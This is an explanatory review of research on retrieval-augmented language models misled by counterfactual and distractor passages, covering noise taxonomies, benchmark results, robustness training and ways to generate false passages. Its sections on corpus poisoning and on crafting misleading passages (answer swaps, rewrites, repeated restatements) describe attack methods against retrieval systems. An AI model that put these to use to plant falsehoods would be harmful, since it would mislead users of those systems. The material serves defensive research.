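# Training retrieval-augmented language models on harmful and counterfactual passages

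## How retrieved passages mislead a language model, and why training is one remedy

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks passages from a document collection, and a language model reads them before answering a question. This gives the model facts that its training data lacked, and an operator can update the system by replacing documents instead of retraining the model. But the answer also depends on the retrieved passages, some of which are irrelevant or false. One group of remedies involves fine-tuning, in which developers continue the model's training on a smaller set of examples that include harmful passages alongside the questions.

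### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and basic design of retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turns each passage into a vector, and another does the same for the question. The retriever ranks the passages by the inner product of the two vectors, which is high when passage and question match, and keeps the top few (five or ten during training). A language model, called the answering model here and the generator or reader in some papers, then reads the question and the passages and writes a short answer.

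In one version of their system, the answering model handles each passage separately and the system adds up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y the answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the top passages. The weight p(z | x) reflects how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true, so a false passage on the right subject can get a high weight. Much of the later work drops the sum and puts the passages before the question in a single prompt, so the answering model must do all the weighing.

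A running example will help. Suppose a user wants to know which club David Beckham played for immediately before LA Galaxy. The correct answer is Real Madrid. The retriever might return any of these passages:

| Passage | Kind | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Beckham played for Real Madrid from 2003 to 2007 and then joined LA Galaxy." | Gold passage | Real Madrid |
| "Beckham captained England for six years and made 115 international appearances." | Distractor about his career | None |
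| "The Lockheed Corporation built the SR-71 Blackbird, a reconnaissance aircraft." | Off-topic distractor | None |
| "Beckham left Manchester United for LA Galaxy in 2007." | Counterfactual passage | Manchester United |

A gold passage contains the correct answer. A distractor contains neither the answer nor a false claim about it, and may or may not be on the question's subject. A counterfactual passage is on the question's subject but supports a wrong answer. In *NOVA* (2026), a method for calibrating a model's stated confidence, the instructions for generating counterfactual passages also require them to sound factual.

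The example in the table is adapted from *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's misleading passage describes Beckham as a prominent player for Manchester United. This is true, as he played there until 2003, but it still misled the model. The table's version falsely says that he left Manchester United for LA Galaxy, which keeps the counterfactual passage distinct from a distractor.

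### What the model knows and what it reads

A model may be able to answer the Beckham question without a passage because the fact appeared many times in its training data. Knowledge that a model can recall from its weights alone is called parametric knowledge. Lewis and colleagues found evidence of this in their own system. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy text from passages would have scored zero on those questions.

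Retrieval usually adds to what a language model already knows. The best version of the 2020 system got 44.5% of Natural Questions right, against 36.6% for the best model in the comparison that worked from memory alone. But a retrieved passage can also displace something the model knew. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly without retrieval. It answered incorrectly when it also read a factually accurate passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character, Cooper Barrett.

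The same study manually examined 240 errors on questions that the model had answered correctly without retrieval, and judged that the added passage had caused 73% of them. Copying explains much of this. On Natural Questions, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage came from low in the search ranking, and in 37% when it came from a different question. So an irrelevant passage can also cause an error without containing the wrong answer.

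Some remedies don't change the model's weights. Yoran and colleagues tried using a small second model to check whether the passage supports the answer. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer the language model gives without retrieval. This filter largely stopped retrieval from lowering scores, but it also discarded useful passages. It would offer little protection against a counterfactual passage, since the sentence about Manchester United does support the answer "Manchester United". Yoran and colleagues also tried putting worked examples with retrieved passages into the prompt. These tended to do worse than examples without passages, apparently because they encouraged the model to rely on whatever it read.

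### Fine-tuning on passages, and scoring the result

Their explanation for the weakness is that ordinary language models never practised answering from retrieved passages. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the practice. Each training example consists of a question, one or more passages and the answer that the model should give, and training raises the probability of that answer. The quantity to reduce is the loss:

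loss = −log p(answer | passages, question)

Suppose the model assigns "Real Madrid" a probability of 0.9 when given the gold passage. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.11. If the counterfactual passage replaces the gold passage and the probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce these losses.

What the model learns depends on the passages it is trained with. If every training question comes with a gold passage, one that contains the correct answer, the model can reach a low loss by copying whichever answer the passage gives. The training data never penalises this habit, so the model can also copy a wrong answer from a false passage.

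Most experiments in this field score short answers in two ways, both of which go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match (EM) gives a point if the answer is identical to a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Take the answer "Real Madrid CF" where the reference is "Real Madrid". EM is 0, because of the extra word. For F1, two of the three words in the answer are right (precision 2/3) and the answer covers both reference words (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

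F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Where there are several reference answers, the best match counts, and the reported score is the average over all questions.

Both scores have limitations that matter here. "Atlético Madrid" is the wrong club but still earns an F1 of 0.5. "Manchester United" and "I don't know" each earn 0 on both scores, so neither score distinguishes a model that repeated a falsehood from one that declined to answer, a difference users would care a good deal about.

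### Distractor mixing

The simplest way to break the copying habit is to put unhelpful passages into the training data and keep the correct answer as the target. Yoran and colleagues published the best-known recipe in 2023 under the name RetRobust. For each training question they drew one of three passages with equal probability:

- the top-ranked search result for the question;
- a low-ranked result, around ninth place on average;
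- a random passage, which was the top result for some other question.

In the Beckham case these might be the gold passage, the sentence about his England career and the sentence about the Blackbird. The target is "Real Madrid" each time. This is distractor mixing: ordinary fine-tuning on whatever the retriever finds, high or low in its ranking, with no search for the passages that do the most damage. (For questions that take several look-ups, such as where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died, they had a larger model write out the intermediate questions and attached a passage to each step.)

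With the two unhelpful passages, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't include the answer, training the model to give the answer anyway teaches it to guess. Yoran and colleagues therefore dropped single-step questions that a version of GPT-3 could not answer. This is only a partial safeguard, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and presumably knows things that a 13-billion-parameter model does not.

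A thousand training questions were enough for Natural Questions, and training took a few hours at most. With random passages at test time, the resulting model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval, so it had more or less learned to ignore them. With the top search result, it scored 45.7% exact match on Natural Questions, while the best prompted version of Llama-2-70B, a model about five times the size, scored 42.4%.

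It is less clear how much of this came from the mixing. Yoran and colleagues also trained a version on top-ranked passages only. Averaged over three datasets, RetRobust beat that version by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.4 points on low-ranked passages and 0.2 on top-ranked ones. With 500 test questions per dataset, the last two gaps are too small to mean much, so the clear gain was on random passages, which a working retriever should seldom return.

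Later researchers have mostly built on the training recipe or criticized it. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) objects that RetRobust and its successors use the same training for wholly irrelevant and partly relevant passages, although the model should ignore the former and pick out the useful part of the latter.

The more serious gap for present purposes is that RetRobust never deliberately shows the model a false passage. The retriever drew on real web search and Wikipedia, so some passages may contain errors, but only by accident. A model can do well on all three kinds of training passage by using the passage if it names a club that fits the question and relying on memory otherwise. Given the counterfactual passage, a model following this rule would answer "Manchester United". Experiments would have to show whether models trained this way follow the rule, but nothing in the training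 data discourages it. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) reports that documents with factual errors affect performance more than irrelevant ones do, which is some evidence that the omission matters. More recently, the experiments in *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) test a training method both on passages that support the right answer and on passages that contradict it.

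### Adversarial training, accidents and attacks

Adversarial training is the older idea behind many of the methods that do use false passages. It alternates between finding the change to the input that most raises the model's loss and training the model on the changed input with the correct answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applied it to image classifiers, where the change is a slight adjustment of the pixels, and cut the error rate on adjusted images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expressed the two steps as one formula, a maximisation inside a minimisation, and argued that developers must first specify which attacks the model should resist. In RAG, the natural part of the input to change is the passages. In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial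 Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) have the model attempt each question with several kinds of passage, then train it on the one with the highest loss. With the toy numbers above, this method would choose the counterfactual passage (2.30) over the gold passage (0.11), whereas RetRobust would have chosen at random before training began.

Training of this kind could serve two different purposes. One is protection against accidents. Document collections contain outdated pages, spelling mistakes and factual errors, and retrievers make mistakes too. A newspaper profile from 2002 would correctly call Beckham a Manchester United player, and a model might repeat that when asked about a later year. Retraining the model does not change how often such accidents occur in the retrieved passages or what form they take, so the sensible measure is average accuracy on the passages that real searches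 return.

The other purpose is to protect against corpus poisoning, in which people plant false passages in the collection for the retriever to find. An attacker can write several passages that all support the same false answer. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can also keep rewriting the passages until one works. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this protection because the attacker chooses the case. A method might handle the falsehoods in its own training set very well and still fail against a kind that its developers did not think of.

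The value of training on harmful passages therefore depends on three questions:

1. Does it beat distractor mixing, which is simpler and cheaper, by enough to matter?
2. What does it cost on clean inputs, that is, on questions whose passages contain no deliberately harmful text? A model that has learned to distrust passages may also reject true ones.
3. Does the protection survive an attacker who knows about the training and adapts to it?

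## Kinds of retrieval noise and how much each one hurts

Developers who want to train a model on harmful passages first have to decide which kinds to include. Researchers call such material retrieval noise, meaning anything in the model's input that doesn't help it answer correctly. They have classified this noise in several ways and measured how each kind affects models that weren't trained to handle it. They often use different names for the same kind of passage, and the harm they measure depends heavily on how they design the test.

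### Three classifications

Fang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of retrieval noise. Relevant noise consists of distractors on the question's subject, irrelevant noise consists of distractors on other subjects, and counterfactual noise is on the question's subject but contains false information. Earlier work had only separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Wu and colleagues take their seven kinds from linguistics:

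- counterfactual noise: factual errors, including fake news and outdated knowledge;
- supportive noise: text closely related to the question that lacks the answer;
- semantic noise: off-topic text;
- orthographic noise: spelling mistakes, such as missing or swapped letters;
- datatype noise: web addresses or computer code mixed into ordinary text;
- illegal sentence noise: strings of random words, such as "history transform cover managed that hand black";
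- prior noise: a false assumption in the question, as in asking which country hosted the 1980 football World Cup, when there was no World Cup that year.

*NOVA*, from January 2026, uses the same three main kinds of noise as Fang and colleagues but divides relevant noise into three subtypes. An entity-relevant passage mentions the right person or thing but doesn't give the fact that the question needs. A relation-relevant passage gives the right kind of fact about somebody else. A theme-relevant passage offers general background. For the Beckham question, the sentence about his England career is entity-relevant, "Thierry Henry left Barcelona for the New York Red Bulls in 2010" is relation-relevant, and a sentence about Major League Soccer's salary rules would be theme-relevant. The Henry sentence looks the most dangerous because it names a club that a careless reader could give as the answer.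 But *NOVA* picks a subtype at random for each relevant noise passage and reports the results together, so its experiments don't show whether some subtypes hurt more than others.

| What the text contains | Fang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *NOVA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a wrong answer (counterfactual passage) | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Related material without the answer (on-topic distractor) | Relevant | Supportive | Entity-, relation- or theme-relevant |
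| Unrelated material (off-topic distractor) | Irrelevant | Semantic | Irrelevant |
| Spelling mistakes | – | Orthographic | – |
| Web addresses or code | – | Datatype | – |
| Random words | – | Illegal sentence | – |
| A false assumption in the question | – | Prior | – |

"Supportive noise" is the name most likely to confuse readers, because these passages support no answer. It corresponds to what Fang and colleagues call relevant noise. Wu and colleagues also use "supportive evidence" for passages that do support an answer, whether right or wrong, so "supportive" has opposite meanings within one paper. The term "on-topic distractor" avoids this confusion.

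The bottom four rows of the table differ in kind from the top three. Spelling mistakes, code and random words are faults in the text rather than in the information it carries. A false assumption is a fault in the question, so even a perfect retriever would not fix it.

### The harm in NoiserBench

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NoiserBench to measure the effect of each kind of noise. They took up to 500 questions from each of several existing datasets and removed ambiguous ones. They then used a small language model to estimate the probability that each gold passage supports its answer, and kept only the examples that scored at least 0.8. They checked the counterfactual passages in a similar way.

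Every question is multiple choice, with four options: the right answer, two wrong answers and "Uncertain". The prompt is zero-shot, meaning it contains no worked examples. The gold passage is in the middle of the passage list, where models tend to use it less effectively.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two columns are averages over seven datasets. The third is the average of eight models on *RGB*, a set of 300 questions about recent news. (Some of the gains printed for individual datasets do not match the printed scores, so the averages are the safer figures.)

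| Passages in the prompt | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Eight models, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58 | 43.01 | 36.04 |
| Gold only | 86.57 | 86.46 | 72.20 |
| Gold and counterfactual | 45.58 | 33.96 | 25.42 |
| Gold and on-topic distractor | 85.37 | 83.65 | 66.21 |
| Gold and off-topic distractor | 88.73 | 86.60 | 62.30 |
| Gold and misspelled text | 83.99 | 83.82 | 66.54 |
| Gold and text with web addresses or code | 86.91 | 88.11 | 78.08 |
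| Gold and random words | 89.89 | 88.11 | 79.63 |

Counterfactual passages do far more damage than other kinds of retrieval noise. They lower Llama3-8B's score by 41 points and Qwen2-7B's by 52.5, even though the correct passage is still in the prompt. Both models would have done better with no retrieval. On-topic distractors and spelling mistakes each lower the two models' scores by less than three points.

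Wu and colleagues separately tested 500 questions that contain a false assumption, where the right response is to point out that the question is factually incorrect. Without retrieval, the eight models did this 79.93% of the time on average. Passages that agreed with the false assumption were again harmful, lowering the average to 34.20%, while ordinary background on the people and events in the question raised it to 88.47%.

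### Why another test found much smaller drops

Fang and colleagues also gave untrained models a gold passage and added one kind of noise at a time. They scored the answers with F1, the measure of word overlap:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 65.56 | 71.43 | 73.98 |
| Gold and irrelevant | 56.14 | 70.05 | 72.24 |
| Gold and relevant | 53.10 | 65.97 | 70.65 |
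| Gold and counterfactual | 51.81 | 63.91 | 69.00 |

Counterfactual passages again do the most harm, but only barely more than on-topic distractors, and they lower the scores of Llama-2-7B by only 13.75 points and ChatGPT-3.5 by only 4.98. Older models are unlikely to be so much better at resisting falsehoods, so the gap between the studies probably comes from their tests. The tests differ in several ways that could matter, and neither study varied them one by one.

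The most obvious difference is the answer format. In NoiserBench, models choose from a list that contains two wrong answers. One of these is presumably the answer given in the false passage, which would then appear both as evidence and as an option. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the model writes its own answer, and F1 gives some credit for a partly correct one.

The false passages also differ in quality. Fang and colleagues swapped the answer in a real passage for a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. If "Valencia" replaces "Real Madrid" in a passage about Beckham, the text may still mention the Bernabéu stadium, and a model could notice the inconsistency. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write a passage around the wrong answer and then checked that the passage supports it. They may also have used more false text. Their gold passage was in the middle of a list, which suggests that false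 passages outnumbered it, whereas Fang and colleagues set one false passage beside one gold passage.

Fang and colleagues also kept only questions for which the retriever found at least two gold passages in its top ten results. Models probably remember facts that appear repeatedly in Wikipedia. NoiserBench includes questions that need several steps of reasoning, but these can't explain the gap, because the eight models' scores fell from 72.20 to 25.42 on news questions that need only one step.

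The answer format seems the most likely main cause, though this is inferred from the test designs, not measured. Either way, scores from the two tests are not comparable, and the choice of test limits how much a training method can appear to achieve. If a false passage lowers a model's score by 5 points, training that completely removes this effect can recover only those 5 points.

### Newer models

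All of these measurements are of models from 2024 or earlier. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested five others, the newest of them from February 2026. They started from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each question into a short reference article that states the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then produced corrupted versions of four kinds:

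- factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong one;
- contradiction leaves the correct answer in place and adds a statement that a different answer is correct;
- a numeric typo changes a figure in the answer but keeps the letter of the correct option;
- relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences.

The models answered 700 questions, each with five retrieved articles. In each corrupted condition, the retriever could find only articles with one kind of corruption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three severity levels where these apply.

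| Articles available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

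All five models did worse with false articles than from memory. Factual corruption is a different challenge from the one in NoiserBench because no article gives the right answer, so a model can succeed only by relying on its parametric knowledge instead of the articles.

Models that knew more were not reliably better at resisting false articles. Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly without retrieval, more than Claude Opus 4.6, but fell to 29.9% with false articles, while Opus fell only to 74.7%. Resistance to false passages seems to be partly separate from knowledge, and five models are too few to say where it comes from. Opus also did better with contradictory articles than with none, so it could often tell which of two competing statements was right.

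Under factual corruption, the plausibility of the wrong answer made little difference. Yang and colleagues asked for wrong answers ranging from the most easily confused option to a clearly inferior one, and no model's score varied by more than about three points. With contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle level of plausibility, where Sonnet 4 scored 41.1%, compared with about 56% at the other two. The researchers set these levels through Claude 3 Haiku's prompts, and no human checked that the "obvious" errors were obvious.

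The small effect of typos and off-topic sentences also needs careful interpretation, because in both cases the article still contains the letter of the correct option. Llama 3.1 8B could hardly have risen from 42.3% to 94.0% otherwise. These rows measure how well a model copes with clutter around the answer, which is easier than coping with a distractor that lacks the answer.

The articles are also easier to copy from than most real documents, since each one repeats an exam question and states which option is correct. The near-perfect scores with correct articles suggest that the models were copying the stated answers. Yang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare models and kinds of corruption, not to forecast failure rates in practice. Used for comparison, it supports the same ranking as the older tests, in which falsehoods hurt far more than any other kind of noise.

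### Confidence as well as accuracy

Wrong answers do less harm when the model gives them low confidence. *NOVA* prompts models to state their confidence in each answer and scores them by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence for a group of answers and half of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.4.

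With only the gold passage, Llama-3.1-8B had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 across four datasets. Adding two counterfactual passages raised it to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on the gold passage's position. On-topic distractors raised it to about 0.14 and off-topic ones to about 0.16. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar jump with counterfactual passages and smaller rises with distractors.

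The models gave more wrong answers when the counterfactual passages appeared, but their average stated confidence barely changed, so a user would get little warning. Distractors made the models slightly more confident, even though these passages contain nothing relevant to the answer. In this respect, off-topic passages are more harmful than the accuracy scores suggest.

### Whether some noise helps

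Surprisingly, some noise seems to improve accuracy in NoiserBench. Random words raised average accuracy by 3.32 points for Llama3-8B and 1.65 for Qwen2-7B. Wu and colleagues therefore classify random words, web addresses or code, and off-topic passages as beneficial noise. Their results for eight models give reasons to doubt this grouping.

Off-topic passages lowered the average score of the eight models on news questions by about ten points. Vicuna-13B fell from 80.33 to 52.00 and Mistral-7B from 80.33 to 56.67. Only three models improved, and the largest gain was four questions out of 300. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models are easier to distract. But Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B improved while all three 13-billion-parameter models got worse, so size alone can't explain the difference.

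Random words do better, raising the average score from 72.20 to 79.63. Most of the gain comes from Llama2-13B, which jumped from 29.33 to 72.33, while the other seven models gained 2.3 points on average. A score of 29.33 is close to what guessing among four options would give, which is suspiciously low for a model that has been given the correct passage. In the free-form test by Fang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B's answers were an exact match for the reference 55% of the time when it had a gold passage. Perhaps the model was failing to answer in the required format, and the extra text happened to correct this. Wu and colleagues list more standard answer formats among their explanations, along with clearer reasoning and greater confidence. Their manual check offers modest support for the formatting explanation. Out of 100 answers per dataset, an average of 26 were better formatted with the noise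 and 23 without it.

Web addresses and code may have helped for a simpler reason. ChatGPT inserted them into passages while keeping the information needed for the answer, so the model may have seen the answer twice. In a control experiment on one dataset, repeating text that contained the answer raised Llama3-8B's score from 79.80 to about 83, compared with 82.00 for web addresses and code in the main test. Repetition explains only part of the effect, because adding web addresses and code to the repeated text raised the score by another two to three points, and adding random words raised it by six to seven.

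Even if this benefit is real, it would concern inference, when a finished model answers questions. Wu and colleagues added random words to prompts without changing the models' weights. Their results don't show whether a model would learn anything useful from training on random words, so they are no reason to put random words in a training set.

### From a classification to a training set

Some common problems, such as outdated facts, fit none of these categories well. Wu and colleagues count outdated knowledge as counterfactual, but the 2002 newspaper profile of Beckham was correct when it appeared. A good reader would notice the date and use the profile to answer a question about 2002. A model that learns to treat such passages as false would lose that information.

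Half-truths are also hard to classify. Wu and colleagues class the true but misleading statement about Beckham's time at Manchester United as counterfactual noise. This fits if the term covers any passage that supports a wrong answer, as in *NOVA*, but not if it covers only passages that contain an error. Developers who generate thousands of passages automatically need to pick one of these definitions, since a fact-checking filter would remove every half-truth.

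The categories also describe each passage separately, so they don't capture whether several passages agree. One example in *NOVA* is a question about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. One false passage gives Blargon-7 and another gives Omicron Persei 8, so they contradict each other as well as the gold passage. If both gave Blargon-7, a model that goes with the majority would be wrong. The test by Yang and colleagues doesn't cover false passages that agree either, because its collection has only one article per question for each kind and level of corruption, and the other four articles retrieved are normally about different questions.

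*NOVA* acknowledges that real retrieval errors may not fit neatly into its categories, but finer categories require more training data. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* argues that training on seven kinds takes too many resources and proposes a shorter list for its own task. Fang and colleagues trained on 4,500 questions, each in four versions (gold alone and gold with each of three kinds of noise), for a total of 18,000 versions. Using the six kinds from NoiserBench that affect passages would raise the total to 31,500, and most of the added versions would contain noise that does little measured harm.

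The same off-topic passages lowered Vicuna-13B's score by 28 points and slightly raised Llama3-8B's, so developers who choose a training mixture by dividing noise into harmful and beneficial kinds would have to repeat the measurement on their own model. A definition based on content applies across models, but it has to specify the whole prompt, not just the added passage. A model can learn to compare a false claim with a true one when the gold passage is also in the prompt. With only the false passage, it has to rely on its memory, which carries the same risk of learning to guess as in RetRobust.

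## How misleading passages are made for training

Real document collections contain false passages, but nobody has marked which ones are false or what the correct answer is. Developers therefore make their own misleading passages, starting from questions with known answers. They can swap the answer in a true passage for a wrong one, have a language model rewrite the passage, or have it write a new one. These methods use fixed rules or prompts, whereas some later work trains an attacker model to write passages that make the answering model fail.

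The table applies each method to the Beckham question, whose correct answer is Real Madrid.

| Method | Input | Example of output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer swap | Gold passage and a wrong answer | "Beckham played for Valencia from 2003 to 2007 and then joined LA Galaxy." | The rest of the passage doesn't fit the new answer |
| Rewrite | Gold passage and an instruction to change the answer | "Beckham spent four years at Valencia, where he was a favourite at the Mestalla stadium, and then joined LA Galaxy." | The new answer turns out to be true |
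| New passage | Question and a wrong answer | "Manchester United sold Beckham to LA Galaxy in 2007, ending his long career at Old Trafford." | The text has a recognisable machine-written style |
| Restatement | Question and a wrong answer | "Beckham's last club before LA Galaxy was Manchester United. He left Manchester United for LA Galaxy." | People spot it easily |

### Swapping the answer

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, identifies answer swapping as the most popular way to test models on passages that conflict with what they know. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out the usual procedure, known as entity substitution:

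1. Name-recognition software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. The researchers discard the rest.
2. A script chooses a substitute for the answer.
3. The script replaces every mention of the answer in the gold passage with the substitute.

When Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to Natural Questions in *Why So Gullible?*, the first step excluded about 35% of the training questions because their answers were not names, dates or numbers. A training set made this way contains false names, dates and numbers, but no false explanations or descriptions.

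Longpre and colleagues describe four ways to choose the substitute:

- Corpus substitution picks another answer of the same type from the dataset. Real Madrid counts as an organization, so the substitute could be Valencia, but it could also be NASA.
- Popularity substitution picks something of the same type from Wikidata, a public database of facts, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views. Researchers can use it to compare famous substitutes with obscure ones.
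- Type-swap substitution deliberately picks the wrong type, as in "Beckham played for September from 2003 to 2007".
- Alias substitution uses another name for the same thing, such as "Real Madrid C.F.", so the passage remains true.

Corpus and popularity substitution are the natural choices for making counterfactual passages. Type swaps, which replace an answer with one of a different type, are usually too absurd to be useful. When a name replaced a date or number, a model trained on Natural Questions preferred the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data.

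The researchers also graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind. They judged the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages, 98% of those with popularity substitution, and 84% of those with corpus substitution. When they marked the answer to the question in each passage, they chose the expected one in 91% of the originals, 87% of the passages with popularity substitution, and 82% of those with corpus substitution.

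A grammatical sentence can still clash with the text around it. Hong and colleagues found such clashes in 27.5% of the swapped passages they examined. In one, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond", because the script had replaced the name of the real founder, Roy Raymond, but not his wife's surname. Another contains the phrase "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season", although the American football team played its first season in 1960.

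Choosing substitutes more carefully may help. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tried answers that would be valid under another reading of the question or at another time. For Beckham, this might be Manchester United, his club in 2002. The model adopted these substitutes more often than random ones on one of their two datasets, but the choice made little difference on the other.

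Fang and colleagues made misleading passages by replacing the correct answer with another. They trained their model to give the true answer when a prompt contained both a true passage and an altered one. Longpre and colleagues instead trained models to give the substitute answer. Fang and colleagues do not describe any check on the altered passages. They made their test passages in the same way, so their test measures only resistance to replaced answers, rather than to false information in general.

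### Rewriting a true passage

A language model can avoid many of these clashes by changing the surrounding text to fit the new answer. Hong and colleagues built the MacNoise dataset this way. They tell the model that it is a novelist and give it a question, a gold passage and the correct answers. The model must rewrite the passage at about the same length to support a different answer of its own choice. In the Victoria's Secret passage, it invented a founder called John Thompson and renamed his wife Gaye Thompson.

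The researchers found no clashes in their sample of rewritten passages. About 45% had small edits around the new answer, and 24% had only a better-fitting substitute. The model had rewritten most of the text in 22% and added sentences to justify the new answer in 9%.

This freedom also means the model can produce a correct answer when it is supposed to produce a false one, as in one of the published examples. The question is when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the reference answer is 1995. The model changed the passage to describe the 2020 season and gave 2020 as the answer. But the Bills did win their division in 2020, so the supposedly false passage is more up to date than the original. Training a model to answer "1995" here would teach it to reject a correct update.

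Asking for fewer changes doesn't fully solve this. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 to modify as few details as possible. One passage gave the minimum vaccine effectiveness that Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, hoped for. The model changed his figure to 50%, as requested, but also changed a vaccine trial's result from 98% to 50%, which added a second falsehood that the question doesn't test.

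More recent work uses rewriting to cover several kinds of deception. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, took 30% of their question-passage pairs and had a language model rewrite the gold passages in three ways, in equal numbers:

- Fabrication adds false statements to the passage. For Beckham, it could leave the sentence about Real Madrid in place and add that he returned to Manchester United before moving to America.
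- Contradiction reverses an important fact, as in "Beckham never played for Real Madrid".
- Reasoning adds a faulty argument, for example that Beckham won most of his trophies with Manchester United and so must have joined LA Galaxy from there.

This produced 300 altered passages among 1,000 Natural Questions examples and 3,700 among 12,344 examples from a medical collection. The method looks similar to those above, but it trains the retriever, not the answering model. The training loss for each question is:

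loss = max(0, s(question, false passage) − s(question, true passage) + 0.2)

Here s is the similarity score the retriever uses to rank passages. If the true passage scores 0.80 and the false one 0.75, the loss is 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the true passage leads by 0.2. The answering model's weights never change, so the experiment doesn't show whether these three kinds of passage would be useful for training it. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the retriever may partly memorise which passages are correct for the training questions and work less reliably on new ones.

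### Writing a passage from scratch

A language model can also write the whole passage from just a question and a false answer. For the NoiserBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues took entities related to the correct answer from Google search results and used them as false answers. They then asked ChatGPT for up to 50 words of realistic supporting evidence, allowing it to invent details and telling it to ignore whether the answer was correct. One worked example in the prompt describes Lyon as the capital of France and the country's third-largest city. NoiserBench is a test set, but developers could use the same process to make training data.

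Pan and colleagues compared new passages with other kinds of false text. They made one false document per question for 1,500 questions and added these to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each document cost between one and four cents. The table gives exact match scores for a system with a neural retriever and an answering model that reads 100 passages at a time:

| False documents in the collection | Exact match |
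|---|---|
| None | 49.73 |
| GPT-3.5's own attempts to answer the question | 47.40 |
| True passages rewritten to support a false answer | 42.80 |
| New passages supporting a false answer | 42.27 |
| The false answer restated in ten ways | 30.53 |

New passages and rewrites were about equally harmful here. Restatements did far more damage, although they are the easiest for people to recognise as fake. This may be partly because repeating the question's wording helps a document rank highly in search results. The scores therefore reflect both how often the retriever finds a document and how much the document misleads the answering model. Even so, developers who keep only the passages that look convincing to people could leave out an easy and effective kind of attack.

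### Checking the passages

Automatically written passages contain mistakes, so developers need to filter them. They commonly use an entailment model, as Wu and colleagues did for NoiserBench. Given a passage and a statement such as "Beckham played for Manchester United immediately before LA Galaxy", this language model estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

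This check removes passages that fail to make the false claim, but it doesn't test whether the remaining passages are believable. "Beckham played for Valencia at the Bernabéu and then joined LA Galaxy" would presumably pass, even though the Bernabéu is Real Madrid's stadium.

A filter also has to reject substitute answers that happen to be correct. Hong and colleagues give the example of a script replacing "Samuel Clemens" with his pen name, "Mark Twain". Wikidata lists alternative names, so a developer could reject any substitute listed for the correct answer. The Buffalo Bills passage is harder to catch because 1995 and 2020 are different answers that were correct at different times, so the filter would need up-to-date information about the question. Questions with several valid answers cause a similar problem. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove ambiguous questions, then reviewed the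 rest by hand.

Human reviewers can catch problems that these filters miss, but they usually see only a sample. Hong and colleagues manually examined passages for 64 questions, while their training data came from tens of thousands. Checking a sample of that size can reveal that clashes are common, as it did for answer swaps, but any faulty passages outside the sample remain in the training set.

### Training a model to recognise counterfactual passages

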